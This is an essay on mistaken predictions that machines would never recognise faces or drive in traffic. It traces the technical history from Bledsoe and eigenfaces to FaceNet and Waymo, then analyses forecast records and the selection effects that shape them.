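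Watanabe (1974), in *Paradigmatic Symbol*, made a similar claim about induction, or reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions. He held that people think with examples, that each example brings to mind a flexible range of similar things, and that people's values make some resemblances matter more than others. He argued that computers use abstract symbols that lack both properties, so they "cannot make inductive inference work without human help". Collections of failed predictions quote him as concluding that pattern recognition is inductive and therefore not a mechanical sorting that a computer can perform unaided.

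Watanabe had already proved a theorem, now called the ugly duckling theorem, that helps to explain why he thought this. In the theorem, every possible group of objects counts as a property that its members share. Two ducklings and a cygnet form eight groups, including the empty one. The two ducklings appear together in two of these, the pair and the full set, and each duckling also appears with the cygnet in two. With n birds there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two birds appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If every property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a cygnet as to another duckling. Sorting birds or faces therefore requires giving some properties more weight than others.

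The theorem is sound, but it applies to people as much as to computers, and it leaves open where the weighting comes from. A programmer can supply it by hand, or a program can learn it from photographs that somebody has labelled with names. If Watanabe meant that a person must tell the machine which features matter, later programs proved him wrong. If he meant only that the machine needs some human help, he was right, since labelling is a kind of help, but his claim then rules out very little.

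### Moravec's paradox

Researchers eventually came to see the difficulty of recognising faces as part of a wider pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers can fairly easily reach an adult standard in intelligence tests or draughts, but that it is "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Recognising a face was one of his examples of what a four-year-old does without effort. He expected gardeners, receptionists and cooks to keep their jobs for decades, which is a forecast about timing rather than a claim that machines could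 never do this work.

Moravec did not think the gap was permanent either. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that when laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but this was not apparent until recently because they had no competitors.

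Moravec compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second and matching a whole brain ten trillion. He judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take about forty, and he expected hardware to match the brain in less than fifty. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from one well-understood piece of tissue to the whole brain. He was less hopeful about neural networks, which he listed among the fads of the 1980s, each of which produces simple demonstrations and then "bogs down on real problems".

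The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which problems will be hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but they get less attention. Even if the paradox is generally true, it gives no reason to think that a hard task will stay hard.

### Measuring faces by hand

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, each recording the brightness of one small square, called a pixel. Suppose a picture has only four pixels. With light from the left, Anna's picture is 180, 160, 90, 80 and Beth's is 170, 165, 100, 70. The differences between the two, pixel by pixel, add up to 35. If the lamp moves to Anna's other side, her picture might become 90, 80, 180, 160, which differs from her first picture by a total of 340. A program that compared pixels directly would rate Anna's first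 picture as much more like Beth's than like her own second one.

Woodrow Bledsoe began working on face recognition in the early 1960s. The scans published with his *A Facial Recognition Project Report* include a proposal, dated 30 January 1963, to study whether even a "simplified face recognition machine" was feasible. History of Information quotes a 1966 report in which he wrote that images of the same face vary with head rotation and tilt, lighting, expression and ageing. He added that matching unprocessed images was "certain to fail" where these varied greatly. This strong claim of impossibility applied only to that method, and Bledsoe was using a different one.

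In Bledsoe's method, a person marked points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer calculated about twenty distances, such as the width of the mouth, corrected them for the tilt of the head, and searched its records for the closest set. Bledsoe called the project "man-machine" because people had to find the eyes and mouth, which nobody could program a computer to do.

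Eigenfaces, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland applied to recognition in 1991, removed the need to mark points. The program averages many photographs of faces, pixel by pixel, to get a mean face m. It then finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the differences between the photographs. These patterns are the eigenfaces, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each photograph x is then approximately

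x ≈ m + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

where each weight w records how much of one pattern the photograph contains. A picture of 65,536 pixels shrinks to a short list of weights, and the program compares those lists instead of the pixels. The statistics, and not a programmer, pick out the features.

Turk and Pentland tested the method on about 2,500 images of 16 people. It named the right person 96% of the time when the lighting varied, 85% when the head was tilted and 64% when the size of the face changed. Its weakness is that the patterns accounting for most of the variation in photographs need not be the ones that distinguish people. Strong side lighting, for example, changes many pixels but reveals nothing about whose face it is. The preface to *Face Recognition*, a research collection from before neural networks became dominant in the field, described the problem as "still far from solved"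 after more than twenty years of work, and attributed this mainly to changes in lighting and viewpoint.

### Learning which differences matter

Neural networks brought the decisive advance, because researchers trained them specifically to ignore differences that don't distinguish people. In 2014 researchers at Facebook announced DeepFace, a network with more than 120 million adjustable numbers, trained on four million photographs that users had uploaded. They tested whether it could tell if two pictures showed the same person, using a public collection of news photographs called Labeled Faces in the Wild. DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time, compared with 97.53% for people who saw only tightly cropped faces. People scored about 99.2% when they could also see the hair and background.

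FaceNet, which researchers at Google published in 2015, shows how the training works. The network turns each photograph into 128 numbers, which one can treat as the position of a point in a space with 128 dimensions. During training it receives photographs in threes: two of one person and one of somebody else. If D is the squared distance between the two pictures of the same person, and E is the squared distance from the first of those pictures to the stranger's, the penalty is

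D − E + 0.2, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose D is 0.9 and E is 0.8, so the stranger's photograph is closer than the person's own second photograph. The penalty is 0.3, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Once D has fallen to 0.5 and E has risen to 1.1, the penalty is zero. After training on many millions of photographs, the network places pictures of the same person close together, even if that person was not in the training set. FaceNet scored 99.63% on the same public test.

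The network learned to discount shadows because its training pictures showed the same person in different lighting. Nobody programmed it to do this or to measure noses. This also answers the version of Watanabe's claim that goes beyond labelling.

### Where to set the threshold

A recognition program still needs a threshold distance, below which it declares two photographs a match. Suppose it measures the distance between the photographs in ten pairs. Five pairs show the same person twice, at distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. The other five show different people, at 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6.

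| Threshold | Missed matches, out of 5 | False matches, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the two sets of distances overlap. A better network reduces the overlap, but somebody must still choose which error to risk. The choice depends partly on how many comparisons the program makes. A false match rate of one in 100,000 is very low for a phone that compares each face with its owner's. If the police search ten million photographs at the same threshold, they should expect about 100 false matches per search.

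### Programs against people

Most people are poor judges of strangers' faces, so in 2018 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms with specialists. They asked 184 people, including 57 forensic facial examiners, to rate how confident they were that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The forensic examiners had three months and could use their own tools. Scores measure the chance of rating a same-person pair above a different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The median score was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for the forensic examiners. Four algorithms, dating from 2015 to 2017, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. In about two years, algorithms had gone from the students' level to the professionals'. Twenty pairs is a small test, and some examiners did better than the best algorithm. Combining that algorithm's ratings with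 one examiner's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests. Its 2018 evaluation used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, mostly police photographs of reasonable quality. The best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Algorithms made more errors when images were poor and when more years separated two photographs, and they could not reliably tell identical twins apart. In July 2020 NIST drew digital masks over faces and found that the share of matches the best algorithms missed rose from about 0.3% to about 5%. Those algorithms predated the pandemic, and developers then began to train for masks.

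Error rates also vary between groups of people. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False matches were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Missed matches varied less between groups. Some algorithms developed in China did not show the higher rate of false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs are part of the cause, although NIST did not test this directly. The same threshold can therefore give different people very different risks of misidentification. NIST now tests new algorithms continually, so the leading programs and their error rates have changed since these reports.

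All these tests measure performance, not whether a program sees or knows anyone.

### From "no rules" to "no machine"

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and face recognition is a standard example. The argument against machines is that nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, and a computer can only follow rules that somebody has stated, so no computer can recognise a face.

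The word "rules" changes meaning between the premises, as it does in the argument about rules of conduct that Turing answered. A network follows exact rules of arithmetic, but none of these rules is about noses or mouths, and the network's makers could write them without knowing how they recognise their own friends.

Dreyfus was right that traits depend on the whole face and that people compare new cases with examples. FaceNet fits both points, since every pixel can affect all 128 numbers and the program compares a new photograph with a stored one instead of checking a list. But, like AlphaGo, it runs on an ordinary digital computer.

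No one has written a good face recogniser by hand, so the rules really are hard to state. Faces suit machine learning unusually well, because photographs exist in huge numbers, each answer can be checked against the person's name, and mistakes during training harm nobody. Success with faces therefore does not show that machines can learn every skill that people cannot explain.

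## Driving a car in traffic

A program that drives has to act on what it recognises, unlike a face recogniser. It must do so within a second or two, among people who react to it, and one mistake can kill. The best-known argument that driving would remain a human job came from economists trying to work out which kinds of work computers would take over.

### Routine tasks and the left turn

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine. A task is *non-routine* if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as code, and their examples were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. They took the idea from Polanyi, who had argued that learning the theory of the motor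 car is no substitute for a driver's skill.

They hedged the claim, writing that the seeing and moving such tasks require "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules". Their economic model, which linked cheaper computers to the rising demand for graduates, required only that computers replace routine work more easily than non-routine work. In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

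The cheque was already a poor example, because a machine was reading cheques even though the task was non-routine by the economists' definition. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported that a commercial system built on their neural networks was reading several million cheques a day.

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane developed the driving example in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). A truck driver constantly takes in sights, sounds and sensations of touch, and they granted that cameras and other sensors could capture much of this. But they wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior". Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* ranks this turn among the hardest manoeuvres for any driver when no arrow or stop sign holds back the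 other traffic.

Levy and Murnane's opening chapter says that the boundary between human and computer work "shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do", and they did not write that computers would never drive in traffic. Later writers made the claim stronger. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Race Against the Machine* (2011) says the book asserts that driving in traffic cannot be automated, and Harari's *Homo Deus* says it described truck driving as a job that "could not possibly be automated in the foreseeable future". The two economists could not imagine finding the rules for driving in traffic, which is a claim about only one method of automating it. Still, they offered the example in a chapter called "Why People Still Matter", and a truck driver who read it could reasonably have concluded that the job was safe.

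A rule for the left turn is easy to write. Suppose a car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the nearest oncoming car is 80 metres away, travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour). That car will arrive in 80 ÷ 15, or about 5.3 seconds, so there is time to turn. At 20 metres a second it would arrive in four seconds, and the two might collide. It is harder to measure the speed well enough and to allow for everything the calculation leaves out. The other driver may be slowing down to let the car through, a van may be hiding a motorcycle, or someone may be about to step into the side road.

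### Three races

In March 2004, three months before the book appeared, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest. Fifteen vehicles qualified and none finished. The best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, travelled a little over seven miles before it got stuck on an embankment at a hairpin bend.

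In October 2005 DARPA doubled the prize and set a new desert course of 132 miles. This time five vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour.

Stanley relied partly on machine learning. Its lasers measured the ground ahead, and its software used the measurements to identify obstacles. When engineers set the thresholds by hand, the software wrongly marked about one eighth of the drivable ground as blocked. The engineers then drove the car, labelled the ground they had driven over as safe, and had the software adjust its thresholds using those labels, after which such errors almost disappeared. Because the lasers reached only a short way ahead, Stanley also learned during the race, using the colour of ground that the lasers had just found to be flat to identify similar ground further off in the camera picture.

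The desert had no traffic, so neither race tested Levy and Murnane's claim. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 came closer. Vehicles had six hours to drive about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base in California, obeying the state's traffic laws and sharing the road with other robots and human drivers. Six of the eleven vehicles that started the race finished it. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won in a little over four hours.

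To qualify, the cars had to turn left across a stream of oncoming traffic. Boss judged the gaps with rules that programmers had largely written by hand, much like the sum above but with more conditions. So less than four years after the book came out, people had found rules that were good enough for the left turn without replicating a driver's behaviour, at least in a mock town with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

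### How a driving system works

Engineers usually divide the job into four parts.

The first is sensing. Cameras record colour and signs, radar measures speed, and most driverless taxis also carry *lidar*, which times the return of laser pulses. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres to the object and back, which means the object is 30 metres away. The software then has to work out which measurements belong to a cyclist and which to a hedge.

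Next the car must locate itself. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. Many systems therefore compare sensor readings with a detailed stored map, which can locate the car to within about ten centimetres.

The system then predicts what other road users will do. In *Dancing with Robots*, Levy and Murnane (2013) used this step to explain why driving was still hard for computers. In their example, a softball rolls into the road. A collision-avoidance system measures the ball and detects no danger, but an experienced driver brakes because a child often follows a ball. They attributed the difference to missing information, since people know thousands of such facts and nobody had found a way to put enough of them into software. By then they counted statistical equations fitted to past cases as a kind of rule, though their 2004 argument had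 hardly considered such equations. A network trained on enough driving could learn to expect a child after a ball without anyone stating the connection, but such events are rare and its training data may contain few examples.

Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and revises both many times a second.

Neural networks took over much of the work of recognising objects in the years after 2012, and prediction followed. Planning was harder, because imitating good drivers does not teach a car how to recover from its own mistakes. In 2018 researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company that began as a Google project, trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of human driving. Small steering errors put the car in positions that were missing from the examples, and the errors grew. The researchers had to add invented examples in which the car had drifted off course or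 hit something. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code that controlled its cars on city streets with a network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Waymo also uses networks for planning, but says that a separate layer checks the paths they generate.

Mistakes in prediction can be deadly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crossing, and the employee meant to be watching the road was looking at a phone.

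Driverless cars can fail even at a left turn. ProgramBusiness' *Self-Driving Cars* describes how Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, recalled all its driverless cars after a crash in San Francisco in June 2022 that injured two people. A Cruise car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would turn off, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car, which was speeding, went straight on and hit it.

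### Promises with dates

While economists doubted that cars could drive themselves, company heads were promising dates by which they would. Strether (2020), in *Insurance Companies Flag "Driver Disengagement" as Factor in Robot Car Safety*, recalls that in 2016 the heads of Tesla, Uber, Lyft and Ford all predicted "Level 5" vehicles within five years.

The term comes from a scale of automation published by SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it constantly. A Level 4 car needs no human driver but works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Strether's summary is a little unfair to Ford, which had promised Level 4.

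| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years late |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars, without steering wheels, for ride-hailing in 2021 | The company that Ford had backed to develop the system closed in 2022 |
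| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date and gave no such demonstration |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

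Tesla had used such promises to sell cars. Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology at University College London, notes that the company announced in late 2016 that its new cars would include "full self-driving hardware".

Successful demonstrations may have misled these people. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without help about 98% of the time, and look finished. A fleet of such cars driving a million miles a week would need rescuing 1,000 times a week. Most of the work is in handling the rare events that a demonstration leaves out. "There's an endless list of these cases," the Carnegie Mellon engineer Raj Rajkumar said in Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017). He was talking about situations in which drivers know they should bend a rule. Near Ann Arbor, for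 example, drivers regularly cross a double yellow line to queue for a left turn.

That article also made a forecast that turned out well. It predicted that autonomous cars would carry passengers or cargo in limited areas within three to five years, but would need many more years before they could share most streets with human drivers. Waymo's public service in Phoenix began three and a half years after the article appeared.

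Automated trucking also attracted large forecasts, and *RoboTruckers*, a chapter by the Cornell sociologist Karen Levy, collects several. A 2016 White House report predicted that automation would threaten or substantially alter 80% to 100% of heavy-truck driving jobs. That year, a self-driving truck's well-publicised delivery of 50,000 cans of beer in Colorado involved a safety driver, four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. Levy expected gradual change, partly because truckers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers.

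In *Computers and populism* (2018), Frank Levy listed autonomous long-distance trucks among three technologies that would eliminate jobs in the next five to seven years, though he expected the losses to be "modest but visible". Russell Sage Foundation's *Which Jobs Will be Affected By Automation Over the Next 5–7 Years?* summarises the paper and lists transport and moving materials among the kinds of work with high routine content. This was a large shift from his position in 2004, but not quite a reversal, because a long-distance truck spends most of its time on motorways, where it never has to turn across oncoming traffic. Even the modest forecast seems to have been premature. The company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with a handful of trucks, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

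### Driverless taxis and their crashes

Driverless taxis now operate commercially in some cities. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It had given about 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

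Comparing these cars with human drivers takes care, because people drive on different roads and do not report every crash. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the most detailed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They based the human benchmark on police crash records from the same areas, counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street Waymo used, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drove most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

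Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where cars turn left across traffic. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but these were so rare that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers in the same areas would have been expected to produce 78 and 26. Because Waymo's cars are new and many people's are old, the study also compared them with recent models alone, and the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

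Waymo took part in both studies, and neither shows that its cars would do as well on other roads. The first left out motorways, and the human average includes people who were drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. But these points don't easily explain differences this large, and comparisons with two quite different benchmarks gave similar results.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND showed why in 2016. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of their covering m million miles without a death would be

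e^(−0.0109m)

which does not fall to 5% until m reaches 275. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a single death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than people in this respect. The study of police records covers about a fifth of that distance.

### What is still restricted

The services remain at Level 4. Waymo's cars pick up and drop off passengers only inside areas that the company has mapped in detail. All six areas it listed in February 2026 have mild winters. Waymo was testing in colder cities, but it had not yet shown that it could run a public service through months of snow.

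People also still help remotely. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to staff, who can suggest a route or explain what the cameras show while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo said in early 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, too few to be secretly driving them. But the cars do depend on them. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that some waited in the road and blocked traffic.

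Some of the remaining mistakes differ from the kind Levy and Murnane had in mind. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The rule against this is in every American driver's handbook, and a programmer could state it in a sentence. The difficulty was getting a system that had learned most of its driving from examples to obey the rule every time.

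A defender of the original argument could point to another footnote, in which Autor and colleagues allowed that machines can often do a seemingly non-routine task if people control the surroundings. They cited Simon's 1960 remark that environmental control is a substitute for flexibility. The car industry once hoped to rely on such control completely. In the 1930s, according to Columbia Magazine, General Motors wanted highways that would communicate with cars, but these proved too expensive per mile. Keeping cars within a mapped area is a weaker form of the same idea. But Waymo controls only its maps and where it drives, not the cyclists, double-parked vans and other drivers in San Francisco, which were the reason for calling city driving non-routine.

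The claim that machines cannot drive in city traffic is false. The narrower claim that nobody could write out all the rules a human driver follows may well be true. Nobody has done it, and the companies that run driverless taxis stopped trying. Nobody has yet built a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather and without asking anyone for help, but such a car would break no known law of logic or physics.

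## What the record of wrong predictions can and cannot show

People said that machines would never beat the world chess champion or drive through a city, and they were wrong. Concluding from these errors that the next claim of "never" is also wrong assumes that the refuted claims are a fair sample of all such claims. To judge that assumption, we need to know how claims get into the sample. It also helps to know how accurate people were when they predicted that machines would succeed.

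### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the record as a whole instead of picking examples from it. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from AI. Wang and Potter searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

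Those dates varied widely. Leaving out any beyond 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Forecasts whose dates had already passed followed the same pattern as those still open, so there was no sign that forecasters had learned from earlier mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues had expected poor results, because research on expert judgement finds that it is reliable mainly where experts soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict AI decades ahead do not.

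The comparison between experts and others is unreliable. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that an earlier paper using the same database had mixed up the two groups. The 2014 figures appear to rest on the same labels. When AI Impacts divided the predictions by occupation instead, the groups looked fairly different. For example, its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people working specifically on AGI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Neither the wide spread of dates nor the cluster at 15 to 25 years depends on these labels.

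Nearly all of these were predictions that AI would arrive, and those that had failed by 2014 failed because it had not arrived. The database therefore tells us little about people who said "never", partly because of how the compilers chose what to include. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that "AI will arrive by 2030" sounds like a prediction, but "AI will not arrive by 2030" often doesn't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a public bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database included Kurzweil's prediction that one would but left out Kapor's that none would, although both men had committed themselves equally.

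People who volunteer a forecast in public also give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. In a survey Donald Michie published in 1973, most computer scientists seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than forty years, but the database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction. So the field may have been less optimistic than its best-known members.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

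Armstrong and colleagues also looked closely at several famous predictions, including one from 1955. That year John McCarthy, Claude Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They assumed that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

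Armstrong and colleagues argue that in 1955 the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The organisers had direct experience of computing and related theory, they had broken the problem into parts, and computers were already doing mathematics considered highly skilled. Yet the tasks proved so much harder than expected that, they say, plausible predictions have rarely been so wrong. That is a little harsh, because the proposal promised only an advance, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did bring a program that proved theorems in logic to the workshop. The proposal's premise that a machine could simulate intelligence is also separate from its timetable, so slow progress over the following decades didn't show that such a machine was impossible. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could still write that nobody had completed any of the tasks, but language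 models now use language well enough that at least one has been completed.

A reader of an early draft of *AI prediction case study 1* suggested that the 1955 proposal was more like the estimate for an ambitious research project than an ordinary forecast. Such projects often overrun, so anyone who had made that comparison at the time would have been more doubtful. The inference from chess also depends on which past cases we choose for comparison. A new claim that something will never happen might resemble the mistaken claims about board games or the correct claim that no engine can run without fuel, and we can't tell which from the list of past mistakes.

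The paper both praises and faults Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of AI. It calls them "astoundingly prescient" because he expected the optimism of the time to fade and gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language. Computer scientists had some excuse for ignoring him, since he had no expertise in AI, but they would have done better to listen. He went wrong by pushing his predictions to extremes and by not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. Still, a prediction that something will never happen can be false and yet be a good forecast for the next twenty years. In 1965, someone who wanted to know whether a computer was about to become chess champion would have learned more from Dreyfus than from Simon.

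Kurzweil's mistakes mostly went the other way. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions about life in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order, counting as true anything that had happened by 2011. Of the 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" (27% and 15%) and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider this result impressive because many of the statements were quite specific.

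Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him much higher scores, crediting him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. A second group of volunteers was harsher, judging 30% true and 57% false according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, though this exercise was less careful and the graders did not work in random order. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. In the grading described in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteers judged 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. He had expected, for example, that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make the caller seem present.

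### A list that only failures can join

Building a machine that does something refutes the claim that machines will never do it, but waiting cannot confirm the claim, because somebody might still build the machine later. So if we list only the "never" claims that events have settled, every claim on the list will be false, no matter how good people are at predicting what machines will never do. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a sample determines what the sample looks like.

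Suppose people have made 100 claims of this kind, of which 60 are true and 40 are false, and engineers have so far refuted 25 of the false ones. The record looks bad, with 25 failures and no successes. But 60 of the 75 claims still open are true, so someone who rejected all of them because of the record would be wrong 80% of the time.

The record would look exactly the same if only 10 of the original claims were true:

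| | If 60 of 100 are true | If 10 of 100 are true |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 90 |
| Refuted so far | 25 | 25 |
| Confirmed by waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Still open | 75 | 75 |
| Share of open claims that are true | 80% | 13% |

Twenty-five refutations show that at least 25 of the claims were false, but not which column we are in. For that, we would need to know how many of the open claims are true, which is what we were trying to infer.

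If someone predicts that machines will do something one day, success can confirm the prediction, but waiting can't refute it. The settled predictions of this kind are therefore all successes, just as the settled predictions that machines will never do something are all failures. This makes it unfair to compare the optimists' undated successes with the sceptics' undated failures.

A prediction that something won't happen before a set date, such as 2030, can turn out right, so a list of such predictions can contain successes as well as failures. David Levy, for example, won his ten-year bet on chess. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, with dates as late as 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of his annual reports on how they were doing.

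Some claims that machines will never do something can't be refuted by performance. Mortimer Taube thought that a machine that beat everybody at chess still wouldn't be playing it. Performance can't settle claims about understanding either, whether they are true or false, so the failed predictions about chess and driving don't show how often those claims are wrong.

### How much failed attempts should count

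The example doesn't show that "never" claims are usually true, because the figure of 60 was an assumption. It also omits the good reply that some open claims have withstood serious tests, while others haven't been seriously tested. If capable people have spent decades and a great deal of money trying to build a machine, their failure is some evidence that it can't be built, but there is no such evidence if nobody has tried.

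Suppose we start by giving a claim of impossibility a 60% chance of being true. Suppose also that, if the machine is possible, each decade of well-funded work has a 30% chance of producing it. Three such decades would all end in failure with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. After three failures, the chance that the claim is true is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.34) ≈ 0.81

If nobody had tried, it would still be 60%.

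The answer depends heavily on the 30%. If each decade had only a 1% chance of success even if the machine were possible, three failures would raise the probability that it is impossible from 60% to only 61%. Much early AI research had a similarly low chance of success. If Hans Moravec was right about how far computers fell short of people at perception, the failure to make them see in the 1970s showed very little about what computers could do. Repeated failures also count for less when everyone tries the same method. For example, the long failure of hand-written rules in Go was much weaker evidence about programs that learn than about hand-written rules.

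A prediction that something will never happen also deserves more weight if it comes with a reason that survives inspection. Garry Kasparov's remark that no machine would ever beat him included no reason to examine. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane did give a reason for their doubts about computers driving, which was the difficulty of finding the rules that drivers follow. A method that didn't need those rules would remove the obstacle, so readers knew what could overturn the conclusion and could watch for it.

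### Claims that have stood

Some claims of impossibility have held up for a long time. Nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine or written a program that solves the halting problem, and there are excellent reasons to think nobody will.

Both claims are precise about which machine they rule out, and their grounds cover every possible design. Strachey's proof applies to any checker, however it works, and the conservation of energy applies to wheels, magnets and anything else an inventor might try. Physicists have tested that law in many experiments that had nothing to do with perpetual motion, so the case against perpetual motion machines does not rest on inventors' failures to build one.

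The predictions about chess, faces and driving had much weaker support, because even the best arguments for them applied only to particular methods, and engineers found other methods that worked.

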